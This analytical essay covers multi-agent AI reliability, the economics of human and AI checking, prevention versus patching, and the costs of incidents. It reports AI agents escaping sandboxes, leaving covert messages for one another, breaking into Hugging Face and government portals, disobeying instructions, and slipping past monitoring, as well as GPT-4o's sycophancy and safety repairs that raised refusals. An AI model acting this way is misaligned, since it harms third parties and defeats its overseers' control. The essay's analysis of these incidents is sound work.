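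Every kind of group did badly at planning because the steps have to be done in order. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting. Most of that work was wasted, and a better checker wouldn't prevent the waste.

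The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The coordinator divides the work as well as reviewing it, and the independent group doesn't take a vote, though voting would be an easy improvement.

Groups can fail for other reasons too. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models sharing programming work did worse than one alone. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told eight models to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share helped those models, and explicit rules for communicating helped the less competent ones.

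### What the 17.2 measures

The best-known result of the Google and MIT study is that independent (unchecked) groups amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised groups. The first figure cannot mean that unchecked groups fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, because single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on the four tests behind the study's average success rates. A group that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

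Kim and colleagues do define a ratio of failure rates:

A = E_group / E_single

From their average success rates, it comes to 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.2, for independent groups and 1.0 for centralised ones.

The 17.2 is a different quantity, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens (short pieces of text) in records of the agents' work. They describe it as the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. They don't give a formula, so readers can't reproduce the figure from the paper. Their description also conflicts with their error count, which lists no coordination failures in independent groups because those agents never communicate.

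The same paper reports a much smaller effect on factual errors. Kim and colleagues found that the rate of factual errors was 4.6% higher in independent groups than for a single agent, and 22.7% lower in groups where the agents or a coordinator checked the work. For every 100 factual errors a single agent makes, an independent group would make about 105 and a checked group about 77. Checking therefore removed roughly a quarter of the independent groups' errors, a substantial benefit but a much smaller reduction than the drop from 17.2 to 4.4.

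Omissions were easier to catch than accumulated calculation errors. Agents left out information they had already established in 24.1% of cases in independent groups and 8.3% in centralised ones. Accumulated calculation errors fell only from 23.2% in independent groups to 18.3% in centralised ones, and they rose to 26.4% in hybrid groups, as agents passed rounding errors on to one another.

### How predictable the results are

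Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success rate from the strength of the AI model, the task and the architecture. It explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). If success rates typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, the statistical model's predictions would typically be off by about 16, only slightly better than always guessing the average.

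Yet the model picked the best of the five architectures for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for random guessing. Both figures can be right. Suppose the model predicts success rates of 60% for a centralised group and 50% for a single agent, and the real rates are 40% and 30%. Both predictions are 20 points too high, but the model still picks the better architecture.

The 87% applies to tests that were already in the statistical model's data. With four tests, R² was 0.513, and it fell when Kim and colleagues added two more. On web research with three newer AI models, the statistical model predicted each time that hybrid groups would do best, but they never did. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid group scored 39%, while a single agent scored 45%.

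The strongest finding is that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues call this a practical rule for choosing an architecture, not a universal principle, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They report that the rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of their test cases.

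These results give limited support to the claim that groups of agents behave unpredictably. An engineer can often predict which architecture will work better on a familiar kind of task, but not how well it will work on a new one. The R² is also based on average success rates, so it doesn't show how much one group's results vary from run to run.

### What a central check costs

A coordinator takes computing time of its own and makes the other agents spend time on messages. Kim and colleagues counted turns, each consisting of a step of reasoning and a response:

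| Architecture | Success rate | Turns per task | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 15 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 31 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 55 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 60 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 98 |

Over 100 tasks, the centralised group has about 9 fewer failures than the independent group but takes 1,630 more turns, or about 175 for each failure it prevents. The extra turns could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for draft emails. Compared with a single agent, the centralised group takes nearly four times as many turns and prevents no failures. On average, then, a company could have avoided the independent group's extra failures in fewer turns by using one agent.

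Financial analysis is an exception. If its turn counts were typical, the centralised group needed about 73 more turns than a single agent for each additional success. Turn counts also measure work, not waiting time, since agents in a group can work at the same time.

### A system that improved up to 128 agents

Communication can take up too much of a large group's budget. Kim and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of agents more than triples the number of turns. They concluded that, on a fixed budget, agents in groups of more than three or four each have too little capacity left to reason. Their own test with up to nine agents gave less clear results, since groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

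*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, ScaleMAS, that avoids much of this communication. It has no coordinator, and its agents never message one another directly. Each agent publishes finished pieces of work in a shared store, searches the store for other agents' work, and cites whatever it builds on. A search returns a limited number of results, so an agent doesn't have to read more each time as the group grows.

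No central judge ranks the messages. Each one has a weight s, which starts at 0 and rises whenever another message cites it:

s ← s + α(1 − s)

If α is 0.2, the first citation raises a message's weight to 0.2 and the second to 0.36. Searches rank relevant messages by this weight plus how well their words match the query. Weights also shrink over time, so a message drops in the ranking when agents stop citing it.

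These citations work as a kind of peer review. On web research questions, eight agents using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 60.0% correctly with the weights and 40.8% without them. Agents also cited messages naming genuine evidence about twice as often as messages naming other documents.

Adding agents kept improving results the longest on a test that Qi and colleagues built themselves, in which agents search software manuals for 20 planted contradictions. One agent found 4.1% of them, 16 agents found 29.4%, and 128 agents found 50.9%. In theorem proving, the success rate rose from 24% with one agent to 56% with 16, then levelled off just below 60%.

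ScaleMAS is good evidence that large groups of agents don't have to get worse, but weak evidence against the idea that unchecked errors multiply. The contradiction test doesn't penalise false reports. If 128 agents found 10 of the 20 contradictions and also reported 190 pairs of passages that didn't conflict, they would still score 50%, and someone would have to go through 200 reports to find the 10 correct ones. In theorem proving, a program checks every proof very reliably, so the agents' work isn't unchecked.

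Qi and colleagues also added an agent that failed at every step, and a group with seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without it. But the broken agent published nothing. An agent that published convincing falsehoods would be a harder test, because messages stay in the store permanently and other agents build on them. Newer agents in the investment-fund experiment picked up faults from an older agent's history in a similar way. Good coordination doesn't make a group safe either, since OpenAI's agents worked together when they attacked Hugging Face.

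Qi and colleagues' results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' because the budgets differ. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing among the agents, while Qi and colleagues let the total grow with the number of agents. Adding agents can improve results while using computing less efficiently. On web research, eight ScaleMAS agents raised accuracy from one agent's 38.1% to 60.0% but took 5.4 times as many turns, or about 3.4 times as many per correct answer.

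### Can human review keep up?

A company can add agents as fast as it can pay for computing, but the people who check the agents' work have limited time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this limit on checking will become the main limit on what AI contributes to the economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, but the cost of verifying it can fall only so far because verification takes human time. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

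The danger is greatest for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Companies still have a reason to use agents for it, because much of the harm falls on others. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, since junior staff learn by doing the routine work that agents take over.

All of this follows from the model's assumptions about costs, which Catalini and colleagues don't test. They cite a fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits their account of lost training, but it doesn't measure how much work people can review.

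The software company that doubled its output provides more direct evidence. People there reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but the number they reviewed per developer rose by about 60%. Careful review may have grown much less, since the number of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer rose by only about 12% per developer.

An obvious response is to let AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because an AI checker trained like the agents may share the faults it is looking for. Suppose agents produce 10,000 results a day, 200 of them faulty, and people have time to check 500. An AI checker can choose which results they see, though it also flags 3% of the good ones by mistake:

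| How people choose what to check | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 190 |
| AI checker that flags 80% of faults | 160 | 40 |
| AI checker that flags 40% of faults | 80 | 120 |

Even the checker with shared blind spots is much better than choosing at random. The harm comes from trusting it too much. If the checker flags 80 faults and misses 120, but the company believes it flags 80% of faults, the company will conclude that there were 100 in total and that only 20 got through.

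The company can discover this by having people check some of the results that the AI approved. The weaker checker flags 374 results a day, which leaves people time to check 126 approved ones. Over ten days, they would find about 16 faults, but the company would expect about 3 if it were right about its checker.

A checker from another developer might be less likely to miss the same errors as the agents, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Kim and colleagues tested one centralised group that mixed companies, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinated agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5. It answered 17% of web research questions correctly, 20 percentage points below the better of the two single-company groups. They measured only overall accuracy, so the coordinator may have caught more of the agents' errors but divided up the work less well.

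## Is it cheaper to repair failures than to prevent them?

Reactive patching means correcting faults after they appear in use instead of preventing them before release. It is cheaper than prevention if the developer notices a fault quickly, can undo the harm and can fix the fault for good. AI developers have sometimes noticed faults within days, but the harm can remain after the fault is fixed, and repairs aimed at a single test have failed on other tests.

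### The claim that late repairs cost far more

Software engineers often say that a fault costs 10 or even 100 times more to fix after release than at the start of a project. Deming and Crosby argued for prevention in factories on similar grounds. One wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions, so a late repair has to change all of them.

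Most of the evidence goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported in 1976 that errors cost more to fix the later they are fixed, and described the effect in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. In a widely repeated version of his figures, an error in a project's requirements costs 1 unit to fix immediately, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. His data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and he found that costs rose less steeply in small projects.

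Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* that nearly every later citation led back to Boehm. A 2004 NASA paper, for example, listed nine sets of figures from earlier work, but only Boehm's came from real project data, and four of the others were made-up examples. Separate evidence comes from engineers at Toshiba and IBM, who told a workshop that faults in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on. Nobody published the data behind those two figures, so other researchers can't check them.

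### A test on 171 software projects

Menzies and his co-authors tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, most of them small. Developers had logged when each fault arose, when they removed it and how long they worked. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it removed, so their figures cover finding a fault, repairing it and checking the repair. The table gives the median time in minutes:

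| Origin of the fault | Removed at first review | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Only one increase in the study was statistically significant. Faults from the planning stage took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 minutes in unit testing, which checks single components. This threefold rise is far below Boehm's fiftyfold. The small differences are more surprising because faults that survive until system testing are probably harder to fix than average, since earlier checks missed them.

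The study doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The slowest tenth of requirements faults took at least 42 minutes to repair at the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing, but repair times varied so much that chance could explain the difference.

All 171 teams also used the Team Software Process, a method that calls for reviews and inspections throughout a project. They removed 44% of their faults before coding began. The researchers say the method mainly helps teams record their work and is too modest a change to remove such a large effect. Two of the four worked for the institute that developed it. Even so, the study shows only that late repairs can take little effort for teams that already put a lot of effort into prevention. The results might be very different for teams that skip the early reviews.

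For AI, the study's most important limit is that its data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that older studies reported steep cost increases well before delivery, so a general law should have shown up in their own data. This is a good argument against a general law, but their data can't test the cost of repairs after release. The study also counts only developers' time. When an AI system misleads its users for a month, the harm to them may cost far more than the programming needed to fix it.

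### Faults that appear only in use

Testing before release cannot find faults that appear only when millions of people use a product in ways its developer did not expect. A developer that releases early finds these faults sooner, while its systems are still too weak to do much damage.

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. Developers would then need to practice for the leap by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI argues that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

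Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of using this essay to rewrite its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the essay subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof on people who want to wait, although the main argument for early release is that much of the evidence appears only after release.

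The argument also assumes that lessons carry over from one system to the next and that the world can recover from each failure. OpenAI admits that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". It also says some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might test them in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users.

OpenAI has since done something similar with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first gave the model to a limited number of its own staff, then suspended access because the model got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better on long runs, and added a monitor that follows each run from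 start to finish and can pause it.

OpenAI tested the repairs by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. But OpenAI gives no rates, and replaying old failures can't show how well the safeguards handle new ones. The first version of the safeguards also interrupted legitimate work unnecessarily, so the repair reduced performance.

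This is good evidence that use can reveal faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing products to the public early, because OpenAI learned all this from a small, closely watched trial, which many people would count as prevention.

### How detection time changes the answer

Suppose that preventing a certain fault would cost a company $500,000. Without prevention, there is a 30% chance that the fault appears. If it does, it causes $50,000 of harm a day until someone notices it, and the repair costs $200,000. The expected loss from waiting is

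L = p × (R + h × d)

where p is the chance of the fault, R the cost of repair, h the harm per day and d the number of days until the company finds the fault and stops the harm. If that takes 2 days, the expected loss is $90,000, and patching is much cheaper than prevention. If it takes 60 days, the expected loss is $960,000, and prevention is cheaper. The two options cost the same at about 29 days.

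Quick detection isn't enough if the harm is permanent or the repair fails:

| If the fault appears | Expected loss from waiting | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| Found in 2 days | $90,000 | Patching |
| Found in 60 days | $960,000 | Prevention |
| Found in 2 days, after $2 million of permanent harm | $690,000 | Prevention |
| Found in 10 days, and the repair holds | $210,000 | Patching |
| Found in 10 days, but each repair has a 60% chance of failing | $525,000 | Prevention |

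In the last row, the company needs an average of two and a half rounds of detection and repair before the fault is gone.

The company can also underestimate the cost of repair if it usually detects faults quickly. If it finds nine faults in ten within 2 days but takes a year to find the tenth, the average is 38 days and the expected loss is about $635,000. Prevention is then cheaper, even though repair seems cheaper for most faults.

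The calculation so far assumes that prevention always works. If the company doesn't know what to look for, spending $500,000 on prevention might remove only a quarter of the risk. That would save at most $240,000, for a fault that takes 60 days to find, which is less than the prevention costs. Better monitoring would then be a more sensible purchase, because cutting detection time from 60 days to 10 reduces the expected loss by $750,000 and works on faults that nobody foresaw.

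If the company bears only 40% of the daily harm, as in the earlier safeguard example, its own expected loss at 60 days is $420,000, so it will choose to patch.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI showed how fast a developer can act when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

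OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | User feedback and internal signals make the problem clear, and OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

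The whole episode took about five days. OpenAI could move this quickly because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version.

Several changes had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it.

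OpenAI had some warning of this fault before the model was widely used. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users' reactions were positive. OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts.

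Prevention would therefore probably have been cheap. If preventing the fault in the earlier calculation cost $50,000 instead of $500,000, prevention would cost less than patching even if the fault were found in 2 days. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it promised to test for sycophancy before later releases and to let behavioural problems block a release even when other results look good.

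Restoring the old model did not undo what people had already done on the new model's advice. Nobody has published a figure for how many people made harmful decisions because of the update, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update reached 100 million of them and led 1 in 100,000 to make a harmful decision, that would be 1,000 people within days.

Some effects were also permanent in the trial of the long-running model. The model published research results on a public website after its users had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other researchers had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. The leak did little harm and may even have helped the contest, but closing the entry could not make the results private again. Similarly, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, later security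 repairs could not undo the intrusion.

### Ten faults and an automated repair team

AI may make repairs much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and violations of privacy.

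Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the results on three to five safety tests, whose questions the agents never saw. The researchers then tried the best methods on another safety test the agents didn't know about, on larger models, and in conversations with an AI auditor that tried to provoke the fault.

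For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the unknown test, but the agents did not eliminate the faults. On the tests the agents were working towards, the best method for deception closed 82% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the best for sycophancy closed only 26%. Deception improved less in the auditor's conversations, where its score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

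The repairs seem to have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, even though Chen and his co-authors rejected any method that clearly reduced this ability, general knowledge or mathematics. Knowledge scores held up well, and mathematics scores mostly did, but the model repaired for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) lost 10 points in mathematics.

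Each of these falls is within its margin of error, but the check could miss any loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If the repairs had no effect on following instructions and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about one time in a thousand. Some of the repairs started from the same model, which makes the pattern weaker evidence, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

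An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. Even if the repair in the earlier example were free, the break-even point between prevention and patching would move only from 29 days to 33, because most of the loss comes from harm that occurs before anyone notices the fault.

The methods that make repair easier can also make prevention easier. All ten faults already had public tests, so a developer could use the same methods to find and reduce the faults before release. The researchers tried this on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. These scores cover only the ten chosen faults. Two of the three researchers are affiliated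 with Anthropic, one of them through its fellowship programme.

### Whether repairs hold

A repair can improve a model's score on the test that revealed a fault but leave the fault in place elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents try to improve a model's score on a single test of whether it obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2% on a second test of the same fault and made the model worse on a third. Three more teams each worked on a single test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and on average their best methods made almost no difference on tests the teams hadn't seen.

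A company that patches the exact failure its users reported may likewise find the fault gone in its next test, even though a slightly different situation still triggers it. Working towards several different tests at once gave much better results but takes more effort than a quick patch. Even then, a small improvement on the tests could be misleading. One of the weakest methods for reducing deception slightly improved every test score but made the model more deceptive in the auditor's conversations, where it scored 8.1, compared with 7.5 before training.

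Fixing one fault can also introduce another. The simplest way to make a model look safer is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long experiment on a model with 32 billion weights, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, and the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original. The best version they accepted scored 21.6, roughly what a model would score by closing a fifth of the gap on every kind of harm. The best one they rejected scored 48. They rejected 73 versions in all, 69 of them for refusing too much.

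Reducing one harm rarely made another significantly worse. The trade-off was between overall safety and willingness to help, as with the filters that wrongly block biologists. A better method might raise the safety score without causing more refusals, but a week of automated search didn't find one.

It is also unknown whether these repairs last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which developers do routinely. And the agents cannot repair a fault that has no test. In Canale's experiments, described earlier, safety training usually failed to remove a hidden fault when the trainers didn't know what triggered it.

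Faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days will be slower to repair. The agents in this study could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt took half an hour. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, and only after three days of work, a developer needs about 30 runs without a failure, or 90 days of computing time, to be 95% confident that a repair has made the fault rarer. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but the test still takes at least three days.

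## What incidents cost, and who paid

OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models in 2026 after its agents got past their restrictions, so we can use its case to roughly compare the cost of an incident with the cost of preventing one. Its published accounts give dates and technical detail but hardly any costs in money. On plausible assumptions, leaving chips idle during these pauses cost the company less than a week of revenue. More than 100 other organisations received notice of unauthorised activity by its agents.

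### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they exploited flaws in a shared software service to leave one another messages and reach the internet, then looked for answers on other companies' computers.

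The agents' main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, which investigated with the research firm Redwood Research, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

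The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the correct answer to their task, but they had read about a public version of the test and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the computing power used for the attack was wasted even when performance is measured only by score.

OpenAI was slow to discover the attack. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. Staff handling an outage in early July did not realise what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had set up a new message board. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the attack, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face had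 announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the messages among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In the previous section's example, patching stopped being the cheaper option after about 29 days, less than half the time OpenAI took.

OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack.

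OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company had left those protections off to measure what its models could do, so turning them on would have made the test less informative, a drawback that monitoring doesn't have.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the missed warnings in May.

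### Two pauses and a shelved model

When OpenAI discovered the attack, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let work resume one project at a time. It also restricted access to the research model that had led the attack, and moved staff to security and alignment.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

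The attack was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability, although Astra had played no part in the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

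The second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September. An agent in training, which OpenAI believed to be offline, found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's report gives the 20th, so NDTV probably dropped a digit.

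OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company also abandoned the affected model, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI planned to start again with a new run.

Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Three weeks later METR and Redwood disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

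OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic had similar trouble when its models broke into three organisations during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. At the end of August it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and it reassigned some 150 engineers. Two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

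### What the idle chips cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reports. That excludes any chips that stood idle during the pauses, whose cost depends on four quantities:

C = (S / 365) × d × a × u

S is what OpenAI spends on research computing in a year, d the length of the pause in days, a the share of research computing that the pause affected, and u the share of the affected chips that nobody put to other use. None of these is public except the first pause's length of 14 days. The second lasted between about 5 and 11 days, depending on how soon after 20 September it began. The other values below are assumptions, with spending set at roughly a fifth to three fifths of OpenAI's reported revenue:

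| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing per year | $15 billion | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| First pause: share affected over 14 days | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Second pause: length and share affected | 5 days, 25% | 8 days, 50% | 11 days, 80% |
| Affected chips left idle | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Cost of idle chips in both pauses | $11 million | $128 million | $866 million |

The high estimate is about 80 times the low one, and the share of chips left idle matters as much as any other factor. Chips from a paused training run can be used for other work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the first pause and prioritized moving safety work to the more secure systems. It could also have used spare chips to serve customers. If it found other work for every chip, the only remaining cost would be delay.

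The table leaves out the cost of delaying the largest training run, because OpenAI hasn't said when the run would otherwise have started. If it was ready on 20 July and needed a fifth of research computing, the 39 days until 28 August would add about $134 million to the middle estimate.

Researchers also lost some of their tools in the second pause. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000, according to OpenAI (2026). If 1,000 researchers averaging $2,000 a day lost access for eight days, they would have gone without $16 million of computing. The real loss was probably smaller, because customer prices include a profit and researchers could fall back on older models.

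Reassigning engineers may have cost Anthropic more than idle chips did. If each of the 150 engineers costs between $500,000 and $1 million a year and spends two months on the new work, the total is between $12.5 million and $25 million. Most of that pays for security the company will keep using, so it isn't simply a loss.

The pauses may also end up costing less than the safeguards that followed them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. If that computing costs $5 billion a year, monitoring adds $1 billion a year, and in about seven weeks spending on it exceeds the middle estimate for the cost of idle chips.

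### Revenue rose anyway

Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, or about $192 million a day, up from the more than $40 billion a year reported in mid-August. At that rate, the middle estimate for the cost of idle chips equals about 16 hours of revenue, and the high estimate equals about four and a half days. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, but that was too early to show much effect from its pauses.

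The rise doesn't show that customers rewarded OpenAI for caution. They may barely have noticed the attack, since it did not affect their data or the products they used. OpenAI was also selling models it had trained before the pauses, and it began releasing Astra in early September. The effect of any sales it lost by delaying later models would appear months afterwards.

Lost sales could exceed the cost of idle chips. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised revenue by 5% for three months, shelving it cost OpenAI about $875 million in sales, slightly more than the high estimate for both pauses. If customers kept using the existing Astra instead, the loss could be close to zero.

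The revenue figures count against the strongest version of the race argument, in which a company that slows down alone quickly loses its market. OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said it would "act unilaterally in the meantime" while the industry worked on shared standards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). But pauses of a week or two test the argument only weakly, because in Lifland's modelling a pause can set a company back by much less time than it lasts.

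### The costs that fell on others

Hugging Face had to contain a break-in it did not cause, find out what the agents had taken, and report the crime before it knew who was responsible. The agents had collected passwords and keys for its databases, code and cloud accounts in four regions, and a company normally has to replace stolen passwords and keys. OpenAI's accounts of the incident don't include the cost of any of this. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent, but The Record, in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, expected the case to raise questions about liability.

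Other organisations learned of their incidents much later. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. In the United States, according to TechSpot, agents used access keys they had found online to obtain Census Bureau data, and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. The regulator said the agents had not reached any non-public information.

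Some of the burden fell on people with few resources. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had been using a German wiki as a message board, and that when its moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI did not disclose the episode at the time. It later said that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that it was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways" (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, had to pause its evaluations and audit its systems after a model broke into a third party's website in a separate incident.

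OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If 100 of them each spent 50 to 500 hours checking their systems, at $100 an hour, the total cost was $0.5 million to $5 million. Hugging Face probably spent far more than the average. These costs to other organisations are small compared with OpenAI's revenue.

Late notice can also make the harm worse. If an organisation learns in September about an intrusion in June, someone else could have used the same weakness in those three months.

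### A cost of safety or of its absence?

Someone who thinks safety slows development would attribute the pauses to safety standards. OpenAI's models could have continued training in July, and a company with lower standards would have let them. Anthropic had already withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The opposite view is that the pauses resulted from running powerful agents without the monitoring that OpenAI already had.

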